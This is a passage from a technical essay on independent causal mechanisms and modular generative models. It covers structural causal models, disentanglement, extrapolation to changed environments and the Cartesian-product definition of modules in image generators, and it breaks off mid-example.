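# Independent mechanisms and modular generative models as a basis for extrapolation to new environments

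## Generative models, causal models and the independence of mechanisms

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, how to produce new examples of the same kind. Training only makes its output resemble that collection, so a good model of one set of photographs may be a poor model of photographs taken under different conditions. Some researchers, many of them at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, have tried to solve this problem with ideas from the study of causation. They start from the idea that separate mechanisms produce real data. For example, the process that determines the shape of a face is separate from the one that lights it. If the parts of a generative model matched those mechanisms, a user could change only the part whose real counterpart had changed and generate data for conditions absent from the training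 collection.

### How image generators work

Most generative models for images work in two steps. They first draw a vector of random numbers $z$, the latent variables, which are not observed in the data. A function $g$, the generator, then turns $z$ into an image, $x = g(z)$. Ideally, $z$ represents meaningful properties. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) mentions the content and position of objects as examples. In a trained model, though, the individual numbers in $z$ need not correspond to properties that a person could name, which causes many of the problems in this field.

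A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder takes an image and returns a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latent vectors that might have produced it. The decoder takes a latent vector and returns an image, so the decoder is the generator. Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the data, which Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, write as

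$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well from the encoder's output. The second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from $p(z)$, a simple distribution fixed in advance. Because of this penalty, a user can later drop the encoder, draw $z$ from $p(z)$, and expect the decoder to produce plausible images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random $z$ into an image, while a second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. A GAN can produce images but cannot compute how probable a given image is. In a diffusion model, a fixed procedure adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image at each of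 many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the learned steps. In the basic version, the noise has as many dimensions as the image, so there is no short list of latent variables to inspect.

Many image generators contain convolutional layers. A filter in such a layer is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a new map, called a channel, and the filters of the next layer normally take all the channels as input. For example, in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) trained networks of five convolutional layers, with 32 filters of 3 × 3 per layer, to undo distortions of handwritten digits. From the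 second layer on, such a filter has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) treat each channel of a hidden layer as an internal variable of the generator and search among these variables for groups that a user can change separately.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. That function, or the conditional distribution that it produces together with the noise, is the variable's mechanism. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the altitude and temperature of weather stations as an example. With snow as a third variable and invented coefficients, a model might read:

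$$A := U_A, \qquad T := 15 - 6.5A + U_T, \qquad S := 120 - 10T + U_S.$$

Here $A$ is altitude in kilometres, $T$ is the mean annual temperature in degrees Celsius and $S$ is the number of days with snow per year. The noise terms $U$ are independent of one another, and $U_T$ and $U_S$ have mean zero.

An intervention replaces one of these lines, or the value it produces, and leaves the other lines unchanged. A hard intervention fixes the value. For example, if $T$ were held at 7.5 at every station, snow would average 120 − 75 = 45 days and the altitudes would stay the same. Selecting the stations where $T$ is already 7.5 is different, because it also selects for altitude. A soft intervention alters the mechanism without necessarily cutting the variable off from its causes. Two degrees of warming, for instance, would change the 15 to 17.

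A counterfactual concerns one particular station. For example, we might want to know how many days of snow a station at 1 km, with a temperature of 9.5 and 30 days of snow, would have had if its temperature had been 7.5. Komanduri and colleagues describe a three-step procedure by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, is to calculate the noise from the observations, which gives $U_T = 1$ and $U_S = 5$. The second, action, is to replace the equation for temperature with $T := 7.5$. The third, prediction, is to rerun the model with the same noise, which gives 120 − 75 + 5 = 50 days. This is five more than the average at that temperature, because the station had more snow than its temperature would suggest.

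A generator needs no abduction step when the user already has the $z$ that produced the image. Besserve and colleagues treat the network's computation as a structural causal model and obtain a counterfactual by rerunning the generator on the same $z$ with some internal variables set to new values. This counterfactual describes the network's behavior, and separate evidence is needed to show that it also matches what would happen to real faces or weather.

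When the noise terms are independent and no variable is its own indirect cause, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} p(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j),$$

where the parents of a variable are its direct causes. For the stations this gives $p(a)\,p(t|a)\,p(s|t)$. Probability theory permits other splits, such as $p(s)\,p(t|s)\,p(a|t)$, which describe the same data equally well. Only the causal one has factors that correspond to the three lines of the model.

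### What it means for mechanisms to be independent

Schölkopf and colleagues add a claim about how these factors relate, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the process behind the data consists of autonomous modules, that changing one leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, station altitudes are distributed differently in Austria and Switzerland, but $p(t|a)$ should be nearly the same because air cools with altitude by the same physics in both countries. A complete list of Austrian station altitudes also would not help anyone guess the 6.5 in the equation for temperature.

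*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats the first of these two claims as part of what a structural causal model means, and the second, independence of mechanisms, as a further conjecture about how nature is organised. That seems right about the formalism, but whether anyone can change one mechanism of a real system without disturbing the rest is still an empirical question.

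Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, a preprint of a paper from 2010, made the claim about information precise. They picture the distribution of a cause as a source that emits values, and the mechanism for the effect as a machine that processes them. If a description of the source helps to shorten the description of the machine, there must be some causal link between their designs. The yardstick is Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The condition, which they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx, is that the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the mechanisms:

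$$K(p(x_1,\dots,x_n)) = \sum_j K(p(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j)) \quad \text{up to a constant.}$$

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate a violation with a cause $X$ that takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, and an effect $Y$ that is Gaussian with mean $\mu + \lambda$ or $\mu - \lambda$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. From cause to effect, the source is a fair coin and shares no parameters with the machine. The same data can also be described backwards, as if $Y$ caused $X$. The source is then the distribution of $Y$, a mixture of two Gaussians specified by $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$. The machine is the probability that $X = 1$ given $y$, which follows an S-shaped curve centred at $\mu$ with a slope that depends on $\lambda/\sigma^2$. Source and machine now share parameters, and if the curve is shifted without adjusting the mixture to match, the joint distribution no longer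 consists of two Gaussians. Janzing and Schölkopf reject the backward description because it requires a coincidence that the forward one does not. However, *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so any practical test has to use a substitute.

The idea that mechanisms stay the same when others change is much older than machine learning, and economists called it autonomy. A discussion in the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* attributes the original concept to Ragnar Frisch, who meant a feature, such as a parameter, that remains invariant when other things change. The same discussion credits Tjalling Koopmans with a version close to what a designer of modular generators wants, in which a relation is autonomous if it can be taken out of one model and inserted in another. Schölkopf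 and colleagues cite Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one structural equation leaves the others invariant, and Herbert Simon, for whom the true causal order was the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Pearl's work draws on this econometric tradition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* record.

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) discusses the philosopher James Woodward, who allows for degrees of invariance, so a relation can survive some changes and fail under others. This matters for extrapolation because a mechanism that held steady between Austria and Switzerland might not hold in Antarctica.

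Mechanisms can be independent even when the variables they generate are statistically dependent. Besserve and colleagues give the example of skin colour and hair colour in portraits, which are confounded by a common factor. If that factor is ancestry, it makes the two colours correlated, but the mechanisms p(skin | ancestry) and p(hair | ancestry) can still change separately. Hair dye, for example, replaces the mechanism for hair colour without affecting the one for skin colour.

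One could object that melanin colours both, so the two mechanisms have something in common. When two variables arise from their causes by the same complex rule, Janzing and Schölkopf postulate a further causal link to explain the similarity. This is reasonable modelling practice, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because one can answer an apparent counterexample by revising the causal graph. They openly adopt the idea as a first principle.

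Schölkopf and colleagues' sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Two degrees of warming at the weather stations, for example, changes only $p(t|a)$ in the causal factorisation, but changes all three factors in the backward factorisation $p(s)\,p(t|s)\,p(a|t)$. The hypothesis is limited to small changes and describes only a tendency, because a move to another country could easily alter the altitudes, the climate and the way observers count snow all at once.

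### Disentanglement, and why statistical independence is not enough

Researchers who wanted generators with separately adjustable properties mostly focused on the latent variables. A representation is usually called disentangled when each latent variable corresponds to exactly one factor of variation, such as position or colour. The common approach was to make the latent variables statistically independent. The β-VAE and its relatives change the VAE's training objective to encourage this independence.

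Locatello and colleagues proved that independence cannot do the job alone. A simple case shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, where $z_1$ sets the size of an object and $z_2$ its brightness, and define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new variables are again independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that takes $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, converts them back and then runs the first generator produces the same images with the same frequencies. But changing $z_1'$ alone changes both size and brightness. No number of images would be enough to determine which generator is the true one. By the theorem, any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density has infinitely many one-to-one maps that preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. For non-Gaussian variables,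 Komanduri and colleagues describe a construction that maps each one to a Gaussian, rotates, and maps back.

The theorem concerns arbitrary models and data, but real images have structure, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that some models may naturally converge on the disentangled solution. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image data sets. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably identify the good models without labels for the true factors. They also found no support for the belief that disentanglement lets later tasks succeed with fewer examples. The models were VAEs from 2018 with ten latent variables, trained on simple images, so the measurements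 are weak evidence about current generators, though the theorem holds regardless of a model's age.

Besserve and colleagues argue that statistical independence is too weak to single out a representation, as the theorem shows, and also too strict, because a model with independent latent variables for skin and hair colour would get the correlation in the photographs wrong. They instead look at the internal variables that the generator computes from $z$. Two channels that depend on the same latent variables can be correlated, as hair and skin colour are, and may still be possible to change separately.

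## The argument from independent mechanisms to extrapolation

To produce realistic data for conditions absent from its training set, a generative model must respond to a change as the real process would. Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, call this ability extrapolation. In a VAE that produces faces, they found the channels of the last hidden layer that control hair and altered the weights that turn those channels into colours. The new faces had fluorescent hair, which is very rare in the training photographs, but the haircuts kept their shape. How well other changes would work depends on the kind of extrapolation they require and on several assumptions besides the independence of mechanisms.

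### Three senses of extrapolation

Researchers use the word "extrapolation" for at least three tasks. Suppose that every weather station in the training data is either low and near the sea or high and far inland, and that the highest is at 3 km. Predicting the weather at a high station near the sea means combining values that the data contain only separately. Predicting it at 4 km means handling an altitude beyond the range in the data. The third task is prediction after a mechanism has changed. If the climate warms by two degrees, the mechanism for temperature is different, so even a station at a familiar altitude and distance from the sea has a new distribution of temperatures. These tasks can overlap. Fluorescent hair, for example, comes from a changed mechanism, and its colours also lie at or beyond the edge of the training range.

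In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict simulated physical systems, including charged particles that move around a ring and exchange energy with an electromagnetic field. Two kinds of network handled an unseen mixture of familiar charges, but only one had a built-in formula for how charge enters the equations. When the researchers flipped the sign of the charge, the network with the formula followed the new motion in all ten training runs, while the network without it did so in one. Every particle in the training data had rotated in the same direction, and the network without the formula had learned this as if it were a law.

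*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys mathematical guarantees of extrapolation and notes that each holds only under particular structural assumptions. A proof that a model extrapolates to new combinations therefore does not by itself show that it extrapolates to changed mechanisms.

### Cows, camels and one changed mechanism

Suppose a collection of photographs contains equally many cows and camels. Grass appears behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, and sand appears behind the rest. In a new environment, perhaps a country where farmers keep cattle on dry land, grass appears behind only 20% of the cows, and nothing else changes. Bayes' rule then gives

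$$P(\text{cow}|\text{grass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.80, \qquad P(\text{cow}|\text{sand}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46.$$

| Quantity | Training | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| P(cow) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(grass given cow) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(grass given camel) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(grass) | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| P(cow given grass) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
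| P(cow given sand) | 0.05 | 0.46 |

A model factored by mechanism has one part for the animal, another for the background given the animal, and a third that turns both into an image. In the new environment it has to relearn a single number. A hundred new photographs of cows would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of four percentage points, and the model would need no new photographs of camels. Schölkopf and colleagues expect modular models to need less new data in general, because a system facing a new environment may need to adapt only a few modules.

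A classifier that predicts the animal from the background has to relearn both of its probabilities, although only one mechanism changed. Real classifiers also use the animal's appearance. Suppose a photograph shows a blurred shape on sand, a cow is five times as likely as a camel to produce such a shape, and the blur is unrelated to the background. With the old numbers, the odds of a cow are 5 × 0.05/0.95, a probability of 21%. With the new numbers, the probability is 81%. Without retraining, a classifier would therefore label most of these cows as camels.

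If the photograph is sharp, though, the shape is enough to identify the animal and the background hardly matters. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes a similar point about computer vision generally, that because people label images consistently, image collections differ mostly in their images and not in the correct label for a given image. A classifier that had learned to rely on shape would need little retraining. The factored model has the clearest advantage when the evidence from the animal itself is weak, or when the user wants to generate photographs from the new environment.

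### The argument in five premises

The example makes extrapolation look easy because it grants everything that the argument needs. Written out, the premises are:

1. The data come from autonomous mechanisms.
2. The new environment alters only a few of them.
3. The model's parts match the true mechanisms, at least as far as the intervention requires.
4. The user knows the altered mechanism, or knows a family of mechanisms that contains it.
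5. The unaltered learned parts still compute correctly on inputs that they never received in training.

If all five hold, the user can replace the altered part and rerun the model to generate data from the new environment's distribution. The principle of independent mechanisms supports the first two. The other three need separate support because they concern the fitted model and what the user knows.

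### Are the mechanisms autonomous?

The example assumed that the animal determines the background, since farmers decide where to keep cows. But the photographer's location may instead determine both. In that case P is not a mechanism, and sending more photographers to the desert would change both P and the share of camels. An unobserved variable can always cause this problem. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, point out that theory leads us to expect a stable mechanism only when the model includes all of the mechanism's inputs, and that researchers can rarely claim this for real data.

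The most awkward evidence for this argument comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They took 16 prediction tasks from tables of data on health, employment, education and politics, and tested each model on a group of people absent from its training data. For each task, they identified the features that almost certainly affect the target. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking, but not high blood pressure, because diabetes raises the risk of it. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate on the new group than models that used only these causal features. If causal mechanisms are stable, the models that used only causal features should have coped better with the new groups.

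Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the features labelled as causal were those whose relation to the target shifted most between groups. They take this as a sign of wrong labels or hidden common causes, and observe that many non-causal features happened to be stable. In their simulation, the causal predictor did better when the effect of the non-causal features changed sign, and worse when nothing changed. This explains the result well, and Nastl and Hardt themselves say that their findings do not contradict the theory. But if, as this explanation suggests, experts cannot reliably pick out stable mechanisms from columns with names such as "education", it is not obvious that a network can do so from pixels.

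The premise of independent mechanisms looks stronger for images than for social data. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of walking around an object, which changes the viewpoint but not the object or the lighting. Physics gives us a reason to believe that the mechanisms here are separate, and we don't have that reason for income or voting.

Data from several environments can also help choose between causal graphs. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores a graph by how many of its conditional distributions change between environments. In the cow example, one distribution changes in the graph from animal to background, while two change in the reverse graph, P(background) and P(animal | background), so the score favours the first. However, this method assumes that environments differ in only a few mechanisms, so anyone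 who uses it to find the mechanisms cannot then cite the small number of changes as evidence for that assumption.

### How many mechanisms change?

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular data sets. Changes in the relation between the features X and the target Y were the most common, whereas most research on robust methods had focused on changes in the features alone. One might conclude that mechanisms change very often.

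But a change in P(Y|X) does not necessarily mean that the mechanism for Y has changed. In the example, P(cow | grass) and P(cow | sand) both changed although the mechanism for the animal did not. Hidden variables can have the same effect. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which happen in the mechanisms, from the shifts that we observe when some variables are hidden or when only selected cases enter the data. Intrinsic shifts can be few even when observed shifts are many. The premise can therefore still be true of the world, but a modeller who cannot observe the hidden variables has to deal with all the observed shifts.

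How many mechanisms change probably depends on what was done to the system. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) starts from elementary actions, each of which changes at most one mechanism, and does not assume that every possible change is a sequence of such actions. Switching on a lamp in a photographer's studio is plausibly an elementary action. But when a diagnostic model is moved to another hospital, or the weather stations to another country, several mechanisms may differ at once. The premise is therefore safer to assume for deliberate, local interventions.

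### Do the model's parts match the mechanisms?

A model can fit the data perfectly and still extrapolate incorrectly, as Besserve, Sun and colleagues stress. For example, if a process has two stages, $v = 3z$ and $x = 2v$, a model with $v = 2z$ and $x = 3v$ produces exactly the same $x$ from every $z$, so no amount of data on $x$ could show that its parts are wrong. An intervention that adds 1 to $v$ raises $x$ by 2 in the real process but by 3 in the model. An intervention that doubles $v$ gives $x = 12z$ in both. How closely the model's parts must match the real ones therefore depends on the intervention.

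*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that with two variables, variation across environments can reveal the direction of causation even if only the distribution of the cause varies, or only the mechanism for the effect.

An exact match may also be unnecessary. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can predict the effect of unseen intervention values if it recovers the latent variables up to an affine map, which may rescale, mix and shift them. One assumption is that the interventions act linearly on the latent variables. In the two-stage process, suppose the data record an amount $a$ that someone added to $v$ in each case. The wrong model can learn that its own $v$ rises by $2a/3$. Its second stage multiplies this by 3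 and gives $2a$, which is correct even for values of $a$ outside the data. However, the data must include $a$, and collections of photographs seldom come with a record of interventions.

### Does the user know what changed?

Independence allows a mechanism to change without the others, but gives no clue to its new form. The factored model can only say what follows if grass appears behind a fraction $q$ of the cows:

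$$P(\text{cow}|\text{grass}) = \frac{q}{q + 0.05}, \qquad P(\text{cow}|\text{sand}) = \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + 0.95}.$$

Someone has to supply $q$. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues more generally that a researcher with no data from the new environment must assume that something stays the same.

If only the cows' backgrounds have changed, unlabelled photographs are enough to estimate $q$. The overall share of grass is $(q + 0.05)/2$, so a share of 12.5% implies $q = 0.20$. If the camels' backgrounds may have changed too, the same share fits any fractions of cows and camels on grass that add up to 0.25, and the photographs no longer determine $q$.

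Researchers often specify a family of possible changes. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each category by a positive factor and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Reducing the share of grass backgrounds from 95% to 20%, for instance, divides the odds of grass by 76. The factors still have to come from data, and tilting cannot introduce a background whose probability was zero. Besserve, Sun and colleagues choose a group of reversible transformations, such as stretching an image, and describe the choice as a bias that depends on the application.

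Simulations by Wang, Priye and colleagues show how much this knowledge can matter. They built into their fluid model the formula by which gravity multiplies one term of the equations, and trained it with gravity at 1.0. At 1.5, its normalised squared error was $6.8 \times 10^{-11}$, about the same as on familiar data, while a version without that formula had an error of 1.06. Then they changed the exponent in the law for pressure, for which they had supplied no formula, and the error rose about a billionfold. A model given the missing formula succeeded. These were small, clean simulations, and the low error for gravity depended heavily on what the researchers already knew.

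One alternative is to learn the family. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) proposes learning how predictions change from one training task to another and applying the same transformation to tasks outside the training distribution. This requires less from the user, but it relies on the transformation still holding for those tasks.

### Do the learned parts work on unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose a network learns to predict temperature from altitude at stations up to 3 km, and a new environment has stations at 4 km. Only the distribution of altitudes has changed, but two networks that agree perfectly up to 3 km can disagree by any amount at 4 km. Independence concerns the true mechanism, which stays the same. It does not constrain what a fitted function returns for inputs outside its training data, so this premise does not follow from the principle. Schölkopf and colleagues write that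 discovering causal relations means acquiring knowledge that holds beyond the support of the data. That is reasonable for a relation identified correctly everywhere, but we can check a learned relation against training data only where there are data.

New combinations of inputs cause the same difficulty. In the original example, 2.5% of the training photographs show a cow on sand, so the part of the model that draws the image has trained on some examples of that combination. If no photograph had shown a cow on sand, that part would never have received the two inputs together.

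*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with world models, networks that predict what happens next when an agent takes a given action. In one training task, the agent pushes a block to a target, so when it is far from the block, it nearly always moves closer. In the test task, the agent must avoid the block. The physics is the same and each position and action is familiar, but many combinations of them are rare in the training data. Across four training tasks and eight variants, the models often failed.

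The researchers also changed the action while holding the situation fixed, and found that predictions changed less where the training behaviour had been most predictable. This suggests that the models had partly learned what the agent usually does instead of what its actions cause. Poor vision could not explain all the failures, because some networks received the true positions directly. These networks planned as well as before, or better, when the agent moved freely, but in tasks that required contact with objects, their prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand.

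These networks had no separate part for each mechanism, so their results do not refute the case for modular models. They do show that a learned function can be wrong even when the physics is unchanged and the values are familiar. The particle simulations provide complementary evidence. With the formula for charge built in, error hardly depended on how far the new charge was from the training value. Accuracy depended instead on whether the particles moved into states that the training data had not covered.

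The best reply, which Nam and colleagues also give, is that a combination of inputs can be new to the whole system without being new to any one mechanism. If temperature depends only on altitude and humidity only on distance from the sea, a high coastal station gives neither equation an unfamiliar input, so a model that has learned both equations correctly can predict both quantities. This does not help with a station at 4 km, where the altitude itself is unfamiliar, or with a mechanism that depends on both of the factors whose combination is new. For example, a model generating its first picture of a cow on sand could learn the cow's back from pictures of other cows and the distant dunes from pictures of camels, but how the hooves sink into the sand depends on both the animal and the ground.

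## What makes part of a generator a module

The third premise of the argument for extrapolation, that a model's parts match the true mechanisms, assumes that the model has separate parts. A trained image generator is a long chain of arithmetic, and nothing in it marks which internal variables belong together. In their paper on the modular structure of generators, Besserve and colleagues propose that a group of internal variables is a module if, roughly, every value the group can take is compatible with every value of the remaining variables.

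### The generator as a causal graph

In the structural causal model of a generator, latent variables feed internal variables, and these feed the image. The graph has no loops, and its equations are continuous and deterministic, so all the randomness comes from $z$. The researcher chooses which internal variables to include, typically the channels of one hidden layer, and this choice splits the generator $g$ into two stages:

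$$v = f_1(z), \qquad x = f_2(v).$$

Consider a toy generator of faces with two latent variables between 0 and 1, where $z_1$ sets how wide the eyes open and $z_2$ sets the length of the hair. It has three internal variables, for the left eye, the right eye and the hair:

$$v_1 := z_1, \qquad v_2 := z_1, \qquad v_3 := z_2.$$

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of all internal vectors that the network can produce, and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of all images. In the toy generator, $\mathcal{V}$ contains only vectors of the form $(a, a, b)$, which form a flat sheet inside the cube of all possible triples. Besserve and colleagues expect that the internal vectors of real generators also fill only part of the space of possible combinations.

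### Counterfactuals and faithfulness

A unit-level counterfactual, as Besserve and colleagues use the term, is the generator's output when it is rerun on one latent input with some internal variables replaced. The unit is the latent input. For example, the face with $z = (0.9, 0.3)$ has wide eyes and short hair. Setting $v_3$ to 0.8 gives the same face with long hair. Setting $v_1$ to 0.1 closes only the left eye.

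The same replacement also defines a transformation of images, the counterfactual mapping. It takes an image, recovers the latent input behind it, and runs the altered generator $g_h$ on that input:

$$x \mapsto g_h(g^{-1}(x)).$$

Besserve and colleagues call the mapping faithful if every image it returns is in $\mathcal{X}$, the set of images the original generator can produce. Setting $v_3$ to 0.8 is faithful because the original generator makes the same long-haired face from $z = (0.9, 0.8)$. Setting $v_1$ to 0.1 is not faithful, since the original generator only makes faces whose eyes are equally open.

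The mapping is well defined only if each image comes from a single latent input. In a generator that sometimes draws hats, two inputs with different hair colours might give the same picture because the hat covers the hair. An intervention removing the hat would then have two possible results for that picture. Besserve and colleagues therefore assume that $g$ and $f_2$ are invertible on the images they produce, with continuous inverses. When every latent variable has a bounded range, as in many GANs, this assumption holds if no two inputs give the same image. A VAE usually draws its latent variables from unbounded Gaussians, so they suggest restricting each variable to an interval such that the restricted model still covers most samples.

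### Two kinds of disentanglement

Besserve and colleagues define disentanglement as a property of a transformation, such as lengthening the hair in every image. A transformation $T$ is extrinsically disentangled if changing a single latent variable has the same effect:

$$T(g(z)) = g(T'(z)), \qquad \text{where } T' \text{ changes only one } z_k.$$

This definition does not involve probability, but training draws the latent variables independently, so it still cannot separate correlated properties such as skin and hair colour.

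Intrinsic disentanglement, a term that Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018), in *Intrinsic disentanglement*, had already used in a workshop paper, makes the same demand of the internal variables:

$$T(f_2(v)) = f_2(T'(v)), \qquad \text{where } T' \text{ changes only the variables in a group } E.$$

$T$ must also turn images in $\mathcal{X}$ into images in $\mathcal{X}$. Internal variables can share latent causes, so this version allows for correlated properties.

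A counterfactual mapping that intervenes on $E$ is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to $E$ (Proposition 1 of the modularity paper). A disentangled transformation keeps images inside $\mathcal{X}$ by definition, which is what faithfulness requires. Conversely, the counterfactual mapping recovers the internal values behind an image, overwrites those in $E$ and runs $f_2$. It therefore changes only $E$, so if it is also faithful, it meets the whole definition of intrinsic disentanglement.

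The proposition also guarantees faithfulness if the new values are ones that $E$ takes in ordinary use and $E$ shares no latent ancestor with the remaining variables, meaning no latent variable influences both. Separate sets of latent variables then determine $E$ and the rest. Any values of the two sets can occur together, so a single latent input could have produced the new value of $E$ and the old values of everything else. In the toy generator, $z_1$ controls the eyes and $z_2$ the hair, so a user can combine the eyes from one face with the hair from another.

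Few real generators will meet this condition. The VAE that Besserve and colleagues trained on faces begins with a fully connected layer, which links every latent variable to every channel. The condition also implies the independence that they wanted to avoid, because groups controlled by separate latent variables are statistically independent. They need a more general criterion for correlated properties.

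### Modules as Cartesian products

That criterion is modularity. Write $\mathcal{V}_E$ for the set of values that the group $E$ can take, and $\mathcal{V}_{\text{rest}}$ for the set of values that the remaining variables can take. $E$ is a module if

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_E \times \mathcal{V}_{\text{rest}},$$

so that every value of $E$ occurs together with every value of the rest.

In the toy generator, the left eye alone fails this test. Its value $v_1$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and $(v_2, v_3)$ can be any pair of such values, so the product of these two sets of possible values is the whole cube. But $\mathcal{V}$ contains only vectors of the form $(a, a, b)$, which excludes, for example, $(0.1, 0.9, 0.3)$. The two eyes together pass the test because their possible values are the pairs $(a, a)$, the hair can take any value $b$, and the product of these two sets is exactly $\mathcal{V}$.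 The definition treats a group and its complement alike, so the hair is also a module.

By Proposition 2, if $E$ is a module, then every transformation of $E$ that stays within $\mathcal{V}_E$ is disentangled. The product structure makes the new value of $E$ compatible with the current values of the rest of the layer, so the resulting vector lies in $\mathcal{V}$ and $f_2$ maps it to an image in $\mathcal{X}$. Besserve and colleagues call a division of a whole layer into modules a disentangled representation.

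Modules can be correlated. For example, let $v_1 = z_1$ be the darkness of the skin and $v_2 = z_2^{1+z_1}$ the lightness of the hair, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both variables depend on $z_1$, and the average lightness of the hair falls from 1/2 for the palest skin to 1/3 for the darkest. But $v_2$ can take any value from 0 to 1 for any skin colour, so each variable is a module. This generator could reproduce a correlation in the photographs and still let a user change either colour alone.

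The converse of Proposition 2 does not hold, because a change can be faithful even when the changed variable is not a module. If $f_2$ set the openness of both eyes to the average of $v_1$ and $v_2$, changing $v_1$ to 0.1 while $v_2$ stayed at 0.9 would produce an ordinary face with half-open eyes. Faithfulness depends only on the final image, which can look normal even when the network has passed through an internal state that never occurs in ordinary use.

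Modularity also depends on which combinations are possible, not how probable they are. With unbounded Gaussian latent variables, $v_1 = z_1$ and $v_2 = z_1 + 0.001z_2$ are technically separate modules, since a large enough $z_2$ can produce any combination. But if a user takes $v_1$ from one image and $v_2$ from another, the two typically differ by about 1.4, which requires a $z_2$ of about 1,400. Training would never have sampled such a value, so there is no reason to expect a sensible picture. Restricting the latent variables to intervals, as Besserve and colleagues suggest, solves this problem because $v_1$ and $v_2$ then no longer count as modules.

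The exact definition is probably too strict for ordinary networks. The VAE trained on faces has 128 latent variables, while a single channel of 16 × 16 positions holds 256 numbers. If a group of channels carries enough information to recover all of $z$, its values determine every other variable in the layer, so the others cannot vary independently of the group. In the published abstract of the modularity paper, Besserve and colleagues accordingly claim only that groups of channels are modular to a certain degree. But the definitions include no measure of degree, so they leave open how close to a Cartesian product is sufficient.

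### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

Besserve and colleagues argue that when the activity of several neurons is closely linked, a single neuron may be too small a unit to have its own meaning. They propose an intermediate level at which a researcher can intervene on whole groups of neurons. The toy generator's eyes are the simplest example.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, about swapping individual coordinates between two internal vectors. Swaps are guaranteed to give vectors that the network naturally produces only if the set of such vectors is the Cartesian product of the ranges of its coordinates, which means that every neuron is a module by itself. If the set is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, which real networks are unlikely to produce.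 A disc of radius $r$ around the origin fails, for example, because swapping the second coordinates of $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

Changing one of several linked neurons can also lead to a wrong conclusion about what it does. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that decides between two classes by the sign of

$$y = v_1 - v_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_4,$$

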